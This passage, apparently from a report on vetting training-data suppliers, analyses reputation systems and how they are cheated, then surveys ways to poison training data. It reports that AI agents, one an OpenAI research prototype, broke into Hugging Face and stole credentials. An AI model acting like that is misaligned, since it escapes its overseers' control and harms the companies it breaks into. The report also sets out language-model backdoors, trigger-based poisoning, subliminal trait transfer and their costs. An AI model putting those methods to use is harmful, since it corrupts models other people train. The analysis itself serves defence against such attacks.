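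## How can suppliers cheat a vouching system?

V and W overstate the evidence for A's data without meaning to. A dishonest supplier can do the same on purpose, and it doesn't even need a second vendor, because it can invent one. Researchers call the creation of many false identities by one party a Sybil attack. It is one of five common ways to cheat:

| Attack | What the supplier does | Weakness it exploits |
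|---|---|---|
| Sybil attack | Creates many false identities | New identities are cheap |
| Collusion | Exchanges praise with accomplices | Nobody checks that the praised dealings took place |
| Slander | Reports bad dealings with honest rivals | Nobody checks the complaints |
| Identity change | Abandons a bad record and registers again | Newcomers score better than known offenders |
| Delayed betrayal | Behaves well until one deception pays enough | A score describes only past conduct |

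Slander, identity change and delayed betrayal work even against a simple track record. Under Jøsang and Ismail's beta rule, a vendor with 18 good batches out of 20 scores 0.86. If a rival posing as a customer adds 20 false complaints, the score drops to 0.45. A vendor with only 2 good batches out of 20 scores 0.14, but it can register a new company and start again at 0.5. A vendor with 98 good batches and no bad ones scores 0.99. If it then sells one poisoned batch, its score falls only to 0.98, even if somebody notices.

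EigenTrust limits slander by setting negative trust scores to zero. A dishonest supplier can refuse to vouch for a rival but can't cancel anyone else's vouch. The rule also means that an honest warning has no more effect than saying nothing.

A simple game that Loiseau (2016) teaches in *Network Economics* shows when cheating is profitable. Two players each earn 1 per round by cooperating. A player who cheats a cooperating partner earns 2 in that round and nothing afterwards, because the partner stops cooperating. If a player values next round's profit at δ times this round's, lasting cooperation is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ), so cheating brings no gain if δ is at least 1/2. If one betrayal were worth 100 rounds of honest profit, δ would have to be at least 0.99 to deter cheating. A supplier that plans to close next month has a δ near 0, so it would gain by cheating however good its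 record is.

### One invented supplier

In the four-supplier graph, A is the only anchor, W splits its vouching between A and X, and X vouches for W. Now suppose X stops vouching for W and invents a supplier, S. X and S each give the other their whole unit of trust. With *a* = 0.2, the EigenTrust scores change as follows:

| | A | V | W | X | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.450 | 0.180 | 0.265 | 0.106 | – |
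| After | 0.385 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.171 | 0.137 |

X now ranks above V and W. X and S have a combined score of 0.308, twice that of W, the only honest firm that vouches for either of them.

They gain because trust that reaches them goes back and forth between them instead of moving on. Let *e* be the trust that enters a closed group from outside in each round, and *T* the group's total. The group keeps 1 − *a* of its total from one round to the next, so

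*T* = *e* + (1 − *a*)*T*, which gives *T* = *e* / *a*

Here *e* is 0.8 × 0.154 / 2, or 0.062, and dividing by 0.2 gives 0.308. The formula doesn't include the number of members, so if X invented a thousand suppliers, the group would still hold 0.308, provided that its members vouched only for one another and none was an anchor.

X can also withdraw most of its support from W without openly dropping W. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, describe an attack on a method closely related to EigenTrust that uses one false identity and two links with very large weights. X could report ten good dealings with W and a million with S, and normalisation would then reduce W's share to almost nothing.

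The developer could weaken the attack by raising *a*. At 0.5, a closed group holds only twice what enters it, and X and S would have a combined score of 0.077, half of W's. But raising *a* would also lower the scores of honest suppliers far from the anchor. In the original graph, where X is honest, X's score would fall from 0.106 to 0.044.

### Why some scores can't be made safe

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that symmetric scoring methods can't resist false identities. A method is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of vouches, so that swapping two suppliers' names just swaps their scores. PageRank is symmetric, but EigenTrust with chosen anchors isn't, because it treats the anchors differently from everyone else.

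In this theory, a cheat can split itself into several identities, link them as it likes and divide its existing vouches among them, but it can't create new vouches from honest parties. A method is rank-sybilproof if no such split lets any of the cheat's identities catch up with a supplier that used to rank above the cheat. Cheng and Friedman showed that no symmetric method is rank-sybilproof, apart from trivial ones that rank everybody equally. Loiseau gives a stronger version that holds even if the cheat can add only one identity.

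The proof of the basic result is short. Suppose supplier W ranks above supplier X. X invents a copy of every supplier in the graph, with the same vouches among the copies. The graph now has two identical halves, so a symmetric method must give the copy of W the same score as W. X owns that copy, so it now matches W's score without earning any new vouches.

Asymmetric methods can avoid this because they score suppliers from a particular starting point, and no vouch leads from there to the copies. Some asymmetric methods are sybilproof, as *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes in its summary of Cheng and Friedman's work. But X's attack succeeded against a method with an anchor, so asymmetry alone isn't enough.

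### Scoring by maximum flow

Maximum-flow scoring treats each vouch as a pipe with a capacity equal to the strength of the vouch. A supplier's score is the most trust that could flow to it from the developer through all the pipes together. If the developer's pipe to A has a capacity of 20, A's pipes to V and W have 10 each, and W's pipe to X has 3, then X scores 3.

A cut is a set of pipes whose removal would separate the developer from a supplier, and the flow to that supplier cannot exceed the cut's total capacity. The pipe from W is the only route to X and S, so neither can score more than 3, even if they vouch for each other with a capacity of a million.

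When scores are calculated by maximum flow, a cheat who creates extra identities can't give any of them a higher score than the cheat could have had alone. Loiseau calls this property value-sybilproof. But maximum flow isn't rank-sybilproof, because a cheat can also rise in the ranking by lowering other people's scores. Suppose V scores 5 and W scores 6, with 4 of W's 6 flowing through V. If V splits into one identity that receives vouches and another that gives them, with no link between the two, W drops to 2 and falls below V's receiving identity, which still scores 5. This example contradicts Stannat and colleagues, who describe maximum flow as safe in both senses.

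A bigger problem is that the developer computes each score separately, so X, S and a hundred other invented suppliers can each score 3. Under EigenTrust, adding names doesn't raise a false group's total, but the group can multiply the trust that enters it. Maximum flow prevents this, but every new name receives the same trust again. If the developer places a trial order with every supplier that scores at least 3, X can turn one honest vouch into a hundred orders.

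Stannat and colleagues prove that such unlimited gains are possible under any method with a few reasonable-sounding properties. Such a method gives a positive score to every supplier that a chain of vouches reaches, ignores names and unconnected suppliers, and never lowers one supplier's score when its voucher endorses another. A method can limit the total gain only if suppliers with the same voucher compete for its trust. Stannat and colleagues acknowledge that some honest suppliers will then score less than they deserve.

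### Limiting what false identities gain

Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, accept that false identities will get in and try to limit what they gain. Their system sends random walks through the vouching graph, much like EigenTrust's imaginary inspector, and applies three limits:

1. Vouches are normalised, as in EigenTrust, so adding more names side by side gains nothing.
2. Each walk ends with a fixed probability at every step, so long chains of invented suppliers gain little.
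3. If nearly all the walks that reach a supplier pass through one other party, the system multiplies the supplier's score by 1 − β, where β is a penalty between 0 and 1.

With a β of 0.5, the 0.308 that X and S hold under EigenTrust would fall to 0.154, equal to W's score. But an honest X with only one voucher would also lose half its score, dropping from 0.106 to 0.053. The penalty can't distinguish a false group from a newcomer with only one customer.

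Nasrulin and colleagues tested these limits on records from the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation whose members manage a cryptocurrency by voting. The data covered 2,057 participants over 153 weeks. The simulated attacker was one of the ten members with the highest reputation, and it added false identities every week from the 20th week. Ending walks early and penalising dependence on one party both limited the attacker's gains, and combining them worked best. The penalty distorted the other members' scores less than ending walks early did.

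They also tried giving old feedback less weight, but this made the attack more profitable, because recent feedback then counted for more and the attacker could supply fresh identities every week. The beta rule's forgetting factor also favours recent evidence, so it seems risky for ratings from strangers, though still sensible for a developer's own checks of a supplier.

### Making an attack cost money

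Payments to honest firms are harder to fake than opinions, because the cheat doesn't get the money back. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use this in *Anduin*, a scoring system for a market in which AI agents buy online services, typically for about a cent each. Anduin scores an unfamiliar provider for a particular buyer by following three payments: the buyer's payment to a known provider, another customer's payment to that same provider, and that customer's payment to the unfamiliar one.

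An attacker can invent customers and have them pay its own provider, which costs the attacker little more than the transaction fees. But to create a route from the buyer, the invented customers must also pay a provider that the buyer already uses. Every route from the buyer to the attacker's provider passes through those payments, so if the attacker spends *m* dollars on them, its provider can't score more than *m*, however many customers it invents. The proof assumes that the buyer's known providers are honest and that no honest customer has paid the attacker's provider.

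Plain maximum flow was a poor guide for buyers because the buyer's own past spending caps every score, which left 78% of buyers with ties between providers. Ramji and colleagues therefore added an amplified version, which raises the cap when several of a known provider's customers have also paid the unfamiliar one. The limit of *m* still holds for this version.

The comparison used a record of 66.1 million payments made between March and August 2026. The record included 813 buyers who later paid an established provider they hadn't used before. The next table shows how often each method had ranked that provider first, and how much an attacker would have had to spend to reach first place, or the top ten, for all 813 buyers.

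| Basis of the score | Correct first choice | Cost of first place | Cost of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Spending by customers who share a provider with the buyer | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of customers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

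Amplified flow was almost as accurate as counting customers who share a provider, and it made first place 23 times as expensive to reach. But $8,259 is still only about $10 per buyer, or 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent. Reaching first place for the largest buyer alone, which had spent $12,612, would cost $291. The attacker also receives the services it pays for, so it could lose less than it spends. An attack would cost more in a data market, where contracts are much larger than these payments, but an attacker who wants to poison a particular developer's model might still consider it cheap.

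The accuracy figures show where buyers went next, not whether the service was good. A market in training data would also need a shared record of who paid whom. The x402 market that Ramji and colleagues studied has one because its payments appear on public blockchains, but developers and data vendors normally keep their contracts private.

### Spies with good records

All these limits depend on how much honest trust reaches a false group, and a patient cheat can earn more of it. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues simulated this in *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, using a file-sharing network with 100 honest members and five anchors. Some of the malicious members were spies. They supplied genuine files, earned good ratings and vouched only for the rest, who supplied fakes.

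| Malicious members | Fake downloads under EigenTrust | Fake downloads with added penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 3% |
| 10% | 23% | 3% |
| 25% | 39% | 3% |
| 50% | 56% | 2% |
| 70% | 60% | 2% |

EigenTrust kept fakes to 15.5% of downloads even when 70% of members were malicious, with all of them supplying fakes and vouching for one another. Spies, which supply genuine files but make worthless recommendations, defeat it because it uses one score for both direct and referral trust, and a spy deserves only direct trust.

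The added penalties use two further scores. A member's "badness" is the total of the negative reports about it, weighted by the reporters' EigenTrust scores. Its "dishonesty" is the total badness of everyone it vouches for. Partners soon accumulate badness and spies accumulate dishonesty, so the system can stop choosing either as a source. With carefully tuned thresholds, it wrongly penalised fewer than 3% of honest members.

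This worked very well in the simulation, but it depends on negative reports, and a developer can't report poisoned data it never notices. Using complaints also makes slander more effective, and Donato and colleagues left for later work the problem of groups that conspire to discredit honest members. Because the dishonesty score is a total, a firm that vouches for fifty decent suppliers, each with an occasional fault, could look worse than one that vouches for a single bad supplier. An average would be fairer to firms that vouch for many suppliers.

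### What the defences cost newcomers

Almost every defence makes it harder for an honest new supplier to get started. Friedman and Resnick, whose work *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* summarises, found that a community with cheap identities has to distrust newcomers, which is inefficient. The developer could do this by changing the beta rule so that everyone starts at 0.1:

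score = (good + 0.2) / (all + 2)

The vendor with 2 good batches out of 20 would then score 0.1 under its old name or a new one, so it would gain nothing by changing names. But an honest newcomer would need six good batches in a row, instead of two, to reach a pass mark of 0.75.

An entry fee or deposit also discourages suppliers from changing identities, but a deposit may have to be very large to deter a serious betrayal. If a deception would earn $100,000 and has a 10% chance of discovery, the deposit must exceed $1 million to make the deception unprofitable on average. A labelling firm with ten employees may be unable to raise that much, while a well-funded attacker could treat it as an ordinary expense.

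Another approach is to hold vouchers responsible for the suppliers they recommend. *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2022) describes Trust by Association, where a member's reputation is a weighted average of its own score and the mean score of those it has invited. Suppose V has a score of 0.9, has invited one supplier that also scores 0.9, and the invited suppliers count for 30%. If V then invites a newcomer that scores 0.5, V's reputation falls to 0.84 before the newcomer has done anything wrong. *TrustDavis* turns vouching into insurance against fraud, so an honest participant can cap its losses from any group of cheats. Under both systems, established firms have a reason to vouch mainly for other established firms.

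Limits on repeated endorsements make it harder for two accomplices to build a reputation by praising each other. Iftekhar, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested such limits in *ReputationChain*, a system for supply chains of registered companies. A good outcome in the *n*th deal between the same two firms gets a weight of

1 / (1 + 0.8 × (*n* − 1))

so the second deal counts 0.56 and the tenth 0.12. The system multiplies this by the firm's number of different partners divided by its total number of deals. It then softens the result so that good evidence keeps at least 40% of its weight. Bad outcomes always count in full, so colluders can't use the discount to hide their failures.

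In a simulation with 10 colluders among 100 firms, the colluders' average gain in reputation fell from 0.37 under a simple average to 0.14, but 73% of them still ended above the trust threshold. The discount also affects honest firms with few customers. If A made 20 good deliveries, alternating between V and W, the last delivery would count for only 0.41, the same as if the three were accomplices.

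Iftekhar and colleagues found one change that helped newcomers. In their system, scores drift back towards a neutral 0.5 over time. When they slowed this drift for firms with more recorded deals, the share of honest newcomers scoring below the threshold fell from 36% to 17%. They did not test slander, identity change or delayed betrayal.

Verified legal identity is the most direct defence against invented suppliers. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* summarises Douceur's result that, except under unrealistic assumptions, nobody can prevent Sybil attacks without a central authority that vouches for identities. For a data market, that authority could be a company register. Checking registrations costs a large vendor little, but it could exclude volunteers and freelancers who produce useful datasets.

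A registered company can also own several subsidiaries, each with a valid legal identity. Iftekhar and colleagues tried to limit this by having administrators rate their confidence in each identity and giving good evidence less weight when confidence was low. When one owner had ten identities and confidence in them was 0.35, their average reputation was 87% of the honest firms' average, compared with at least 108% under three simpler methods. But about 98% of the owner's identities still passed the threshold for trust, and the discount worked only because the administrators already doubted those identities.

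If the developer learned that X and S had the same owner, it could treat them as one firm and ignore their endorsements of each other. The merged firm would then vouch for nobody, so EigenTrust would return the firm's trust to the anchor, and the firm's score would be 0.082 instead of 0.308. The developer would need reliable ownership records to do this, and even those wouldn't reveal an accomplice with a different owner.

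## How does harmful data enter through suppliers that look sound?

Harmful data can reach the developer even if every supplier, and everyone who vouches for them, is honest. An outsider can change a web page before a supplier copies it, break into a firm that stores the data, or influence a model that generates it. The suppliers' signatures, track records and endorsements would look the same as before.

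### Links whose contents change

Datasets such as LAION-5B list links to pictures instead of containing them, so a picture can change after the publisher has checked it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an outsider could exploit this. If a website owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can take it over and put any picture at an address that a dataset still lists.

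In August 2022 the researchers measured how much of each dataset depended on expired domains, and how much of it $1,000 would buy:

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Minimum share that $1,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en (part of LAION-5B) | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

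At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of the dataset, and a model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of their trials. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to build, so some of its domains had expired before its release.

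The researchers looked for signs that someone had already used this method against Conceptual Captions 3M or LAION-400M and found none. The closest match was a domain reseller that showed an advertisement in place of the original pictures.

After the researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B, began publishing SHA-256 hashes of their pictures. They also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. The hashes stop this attack only if downloaders check them. PubFig and another old dataset already had hashes, but almost none of the scripts people used to download them checked the hashes.

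Checking hashes also shrinks the dataset. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Sites had probably just resized or re-encoded many of the rest, but a developer that enforced the hashes would have to discard 62% of what it could download. A hash that ignores small changes would save many of these pictures, but an attacker can design a harmful picture to pass it.

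### Edits and comments that an honest crawler collects

Wikipedia's volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but developers usually train on periodic snapshots of the site, which permanently keep whatever each article contained when it was copied. Because Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate to within about half an hour when each one would be copied. About a third of corrections took more than an hour, so a well-timed malicious edit would often have ended up in the snapshot.

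Researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot, and from about 1% to 25% in other languages. They based these estimates on past edits and changed nothing on Wikipedia. Bans or limits on rapid editing would lower the figures. The researchers recommended copying articles in a random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted moderators' corrections before release. About half of the corrections they studied came within five minutes, and 90% within a day.

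Attackers can also add text to pages they don't own by posting comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of pages sampled from Common Crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The chance for a random page is therefore

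0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Online advertisements turned out not to work for attackers, because the crawler doesn't save the ads' text.

The estimate covers one set of filters, and some sites may block automated comments in ways the saved pages don't show. In the example chain, A could remove much of the risk by stripping out comments or filtering them separately from the main text. C could not easily reduce the risk by vetting websites, since a reputable newspaper may have an open comment section.

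### How many documents are enough?

Whether these small percentages matter depends on how much poisoned data it takes to compromise a model. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more data, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

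The poisoned documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case, the behaviour was producing gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The figure of 250 is not a safety threshold, because the experiments have important limits. Gibberish is easy to measure but not very useful to most attackers, and more complex behaviours may need more examples. In a separate test, with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their more general finding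 is that adding clean data did little to dilute the poison.

Combining this figure with their own estimate, Graf and colleagues calculated that at a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into a training set, which is feasible with automated tools. This probably makes the attack look too easy, because the documents in the backdoor experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged about 38 words.

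Their own training experiments used more comments. They planted text promoting one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. At the lowest dose, 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model favoured the attacker's choice in 63.7% of tests, compared with 52.5% without the planted text. That dose is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. To reach it, an attacker would have to post on nearly eight million pages. After the model was trained as an assistant, the difference shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3.

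### Dishonest and careless labellers

Attackers may find it easier to corrupt the smaller datasets that developers use for fine-tuning, since people write many of the examples by hand. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that nobody has closely studied how practical this would be.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on the amount of clean data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally and did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned one. A developer could therefore test the finished model, find nothing wrong and give a good rating to the labelling firm that supplied the poisoned examples.

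Souly and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which 100 poisoned examples taught a language model to treat a chosen phrase as negative. One dishonest worker at a large labelling firm could write that many. Other researchers have planted backdoors through preference judgements.

Careless labelling is, as far as anyone knows, much more common than sabotage, but it is usually less dangerous. Carlini and colleagues note that large models can tolerate a lot of random error. However, a tiny amount of deliberately chosen error can change a model's behaviour. Two labelling firms with the same error rate may therefore pose very different risks. Carelessness does more harm when many workers make the same mistake, for instance because their instructions were wrong.

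Buyers usually know little about labellers' working conditions. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that the labelling firm Mercor has long shifts, inexperienced managers and workers who don't know whose model they are training. These conditions could plausibly cause mistakes, but they don't show that Mercor's data was bad. No case of a labelling firm knowingly delivering poisoned data appears to be public.

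### Break-ins at Mercor and Hugging Face

Mercor suffered one of the most serious known breaches at a supplier of training data. It hires specialists such as doctors and lawyers to produce data for customers that have included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026 it disclosed that hackers had got in through LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects software to AI services. Someone had inserted malicious code into the library, and Mercor said it was "one of thousands" of victims, according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*.

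A group called Lapsus$ said it had taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, and posted samples that included internal messages and videos of contractors. Mercor did not confirm the size of the theft or that the samples were genuine. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* points out that it was unclear how much of the stolen material was training data. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and contractors filed five lawsuits.

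The public accounts describe theft and do not report that anyone altered the data. But the break-in began with LiteLLM, which none of the supplier ratings in earlier sections would have covered. A provenance record for Mercor's data might list the experts, the reviewers and the sources they used, but it would be unlikely to list LiteLLM. Mercor's commercial standing also recovered quickly. By July it was in talks at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its earlier one, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Investors may have had good reasons for this, but a high valuation is poor evidence that a supplier's systems are secure.

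In the second case, in July 2026, intruders used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face, a host that thousands of developers use. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads, which let it run code on one of the company's machines. The intruders then stole credentials and spent a weekend moving through several internal systems, all before anyone trained a model on the dataset.

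The intruders at Hugging Face were AI agents. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its own models had been involved (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI (2026) said that one was an internal research prototype, since deactivated. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to concern cybersecurity tests and their solutions, according to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

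Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and found no evidence of tampering with public datasets or models. But Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such findings apply only to the machines and logs that investigators examined. A developer that had recorded a dataset's hash before the break-in could check for itself whether the files had changed, but one downloading the dataset for the first time would have to rely on the host's investigation, unless the dataset's creator had published a signed hash elsewhere.

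### Traits that pass through model-generated data

Harmful influence can also enter through data that a supplier generates with a model, sometimes without any identifiable harmful example. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. A model with a trait such as a fondness for owls generated strings of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquired the same trait, although the numbers had no apparent connection to it. The effect almost disappeared when the two models came from different families, so it seemed to be a limited threat to a buyer whose model differed from the supplier's.

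In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) removed much of that limitation. They told a model to love a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers looked like harmless, concise writing, but models from other families trained on them often named the subject as their favourite.

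The researchers tried ten ways of cleaning the data, and also removed a random tenth of it as a control. One method used a language model, given a full description of the attack, to screen for suspicious answers, but it flagged less than 6% of them. Another used a model to paraphrase every answer. The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the chosen subject as its favourite after training on the cleaned data. Models trained on data untouched by the attack almost never did so.

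| Chosen subject | Random tenth removed | Informed model removes suspicious answers | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Draganov and colleagues suspect that models from different families learn similar associations between subjects and writing styles, but they have not identified which features of the text transmit the preference. They also made a version in which the preference appeared mainly after a trigger. Questioning the finished model directly often exposed the preference in the version without a trigger, but was much less reliable for the version with one.

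But the attack needs a lot of poisoned data. In the main experiments every example came from the biased model, and in the version with a trigger half of them did. The attack's strength depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number, so 2,000 out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. The experiments also covered only short answers, and the group did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern.

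More ordinary data poisoning usually fails to spread through generated data. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, trained models on poisoned examples, then used those models to generate new training data. The poison appeared in at most 1.1% of the new examples, and usually in far fewer. For example, a model trained to praise a certain politician will pass on that praise only when someone asks about the politician. Fewer than one in 400 of the questions they examined concerned any of the poisoned topics.

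But when the group hid the attacker's message inside answers to unrelated questions, the model learned to insert it almost anywhere. With 2% of its training data poisoned, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model put the message into as many as 88% of its new answers. With a better disguised version, the message appeared in 14% to 58% of answers. A detector that looked for abrupt changes in the text caught 87% of the poisoned examples in a crude version but only about 30% in the better disguised ones, and it wrongly flagged 14% of clean examples. Unlike the preferences in *Phantom Transfer*, the message is visible in the text, so someone who knows what to look for can find it.

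Graf and colleagues found that rewriting data with a model removed unnatural poisoned text, such as strings meant to trigger gibberish, but preserved about two thirds of the false claims they had planted. If A rewrites C's pages to improve their style, some false claims may therefore remain and be better written than before.

### What should change in a supplier's score?

Suppose supplier V delivers a million documents, of which 250 contain a backdoor and the rest are excellent, for an average quality of 99.975%. Supplier W delivers a million documents with random mistakes in 5% of them, for an average of 95%. A ranking by average quality puts V first, although V's data is probably more dangerous.

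It is also a mistake to weight a supplier's risk by its share of the data. Suppose the developer buys 1% of its data from each of ten small suppliers, and each has a 2% chance of passing on enough poison to plant a backdoor. Weighting by share gives a total risk of only 0.2%. But if the suppliers fail independently, the chance that at least one of them delivers the poison is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18, or 18%

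By the same reasoning, a developer that trains on copies of a batch from both V and W needs both copies to be sound if either could plant a backdoor. The chance of that is 0.72 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.616, compared with 0.684 for V alone. Adding W helps when the developer needs only one sound copy, because it raises the chance of getting at least one from 0.684 to 0.716.

A supplier's share of the data does matter for traits like those in *Phantom Transfer*, which depend on the percentage of poisoned data. The developer could limit how much of its fine-tuning data comes from any one generating model. The limit should apply to each model, not each vendor, because V and W might both sell data from the same model. The developer should also ask for the instructions the vendor gave the model, since a hidden instruction was the only source of the bias in those experiments. A dishonest vendor could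 omit that instruction.

Past deliveries are poor evidence of whether a host has been broken into, because its record doesn't change when an intruder gets in. So the developer could rate each supplier's exposure separately, based on how many people can add or change data, whether anyone reviews their changes, and how soon the supplier would report a breach. Supplier C would rate badly even if its staff never made a mistake, because anyone can put text on the pages it copies.

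## What can a buyer test for itself, and what should it do with doubtful data?

The developer doesn't have to rely only on scores and records, because it can also test the data itself. Each kind of test tends to miss something:

| Test | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an archived copy | Changes made since the archive saved the data | Anything false or harmful in the original |
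| Hidden items with known answers | Careless or unqualified labellers | A few deliberate changes to other items |
| Repeat labelling by a second firm | Labelling mistakes | Mistakes that both firms make |
| Search for duplicates and overlap | Data the developer already owns, leaked test questions | Heavily reworded copies |
| Anomaly filter | Corrupt or odd-looking records | Harmful examples that look normal |
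| Small training runs | Data that lowers a model's general ability | Behaviour that appears only after a trigger |
| Data attribution | The examples behind a known bad behaviour | Behaviour that nobody has noticed |

### How many items should the developer inspect?

A random sample works well for finding common faults. If V mislabels 2% of its items, a sample of 300 has a 99.8% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.98³⁰⁰). A sample of 400 will contain about eight mistakes, and the estimated error rate will usually fall between 0.6% and 3.4%. One person can check that many simple labels in a day or two.

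Rare faults are much harder to find. Suppose V's dataset has a billion documents, and 250 of them are harmful, the number that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The chance that a random sample of a million contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.00000025)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.25) = 0.22, or 22%

Reviewers must also recognise a harmful document when they read one. If they notice only half of those they read, the chance of finding one falls to 12%. At a minute per document, reading the sample would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. The developer would need to sample 12 million documents for a 95% chance of drawing at least one harmful one.

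A clean sample is also weak evidence that the whole dataset is clean. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of *n* items contains no faults, the true fault rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. So if a buyer finds no harmful documents in a sample of a million, a dataset of a billion could still contain 3,000 of them, 12 times as many as the attack needs.

Software can scan every document, but it can produce many false alarms. In a dataset of a billion documents, a filter that caught all 250 harmful ones but wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would leave the developer with about a million to inspect.

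A buyer is more likely to find harmful documents if it samples mainly from the places outsiders can most easily change, such as comment sections and recently re-registered domains. If all 250 harmful documents were in one tenth of the data, a sample of a million documents from that tenth would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them.

### Testing labels

A developer that commissions labels can check workers' accuracy by mixing in items whose answers it already knows. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of these hidden items should be about the square root of the number of labels a worker supplies, or 100 for 10,000 labels. It also warns that workers learn to recognise the items if the developer keeps reusing a small pool. They can then answer those carefully and rush the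 rest.

Even one test item mixed in with the real ones can expose poor work. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers spent almost £800 on human annotations. They had screened the participants, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing an attention check, which they designed to be simple and visible. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed, whereas the language models Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed.

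A correct answer to a hidden item doesn't show that a person gave it. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that passed 99.8% of quality checks over 6,000 trials. Specialised detectors may do better. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that a detector from Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, caught all 125 AI-completed surveys and misjudged none of 124 human ones. But Prolific's own staff took part in the test, and by the 3/*n* rule the detector could still miss about 2% of AI-completed surveys. A labelling firm trying to hide its use of models might also be harder to catch.

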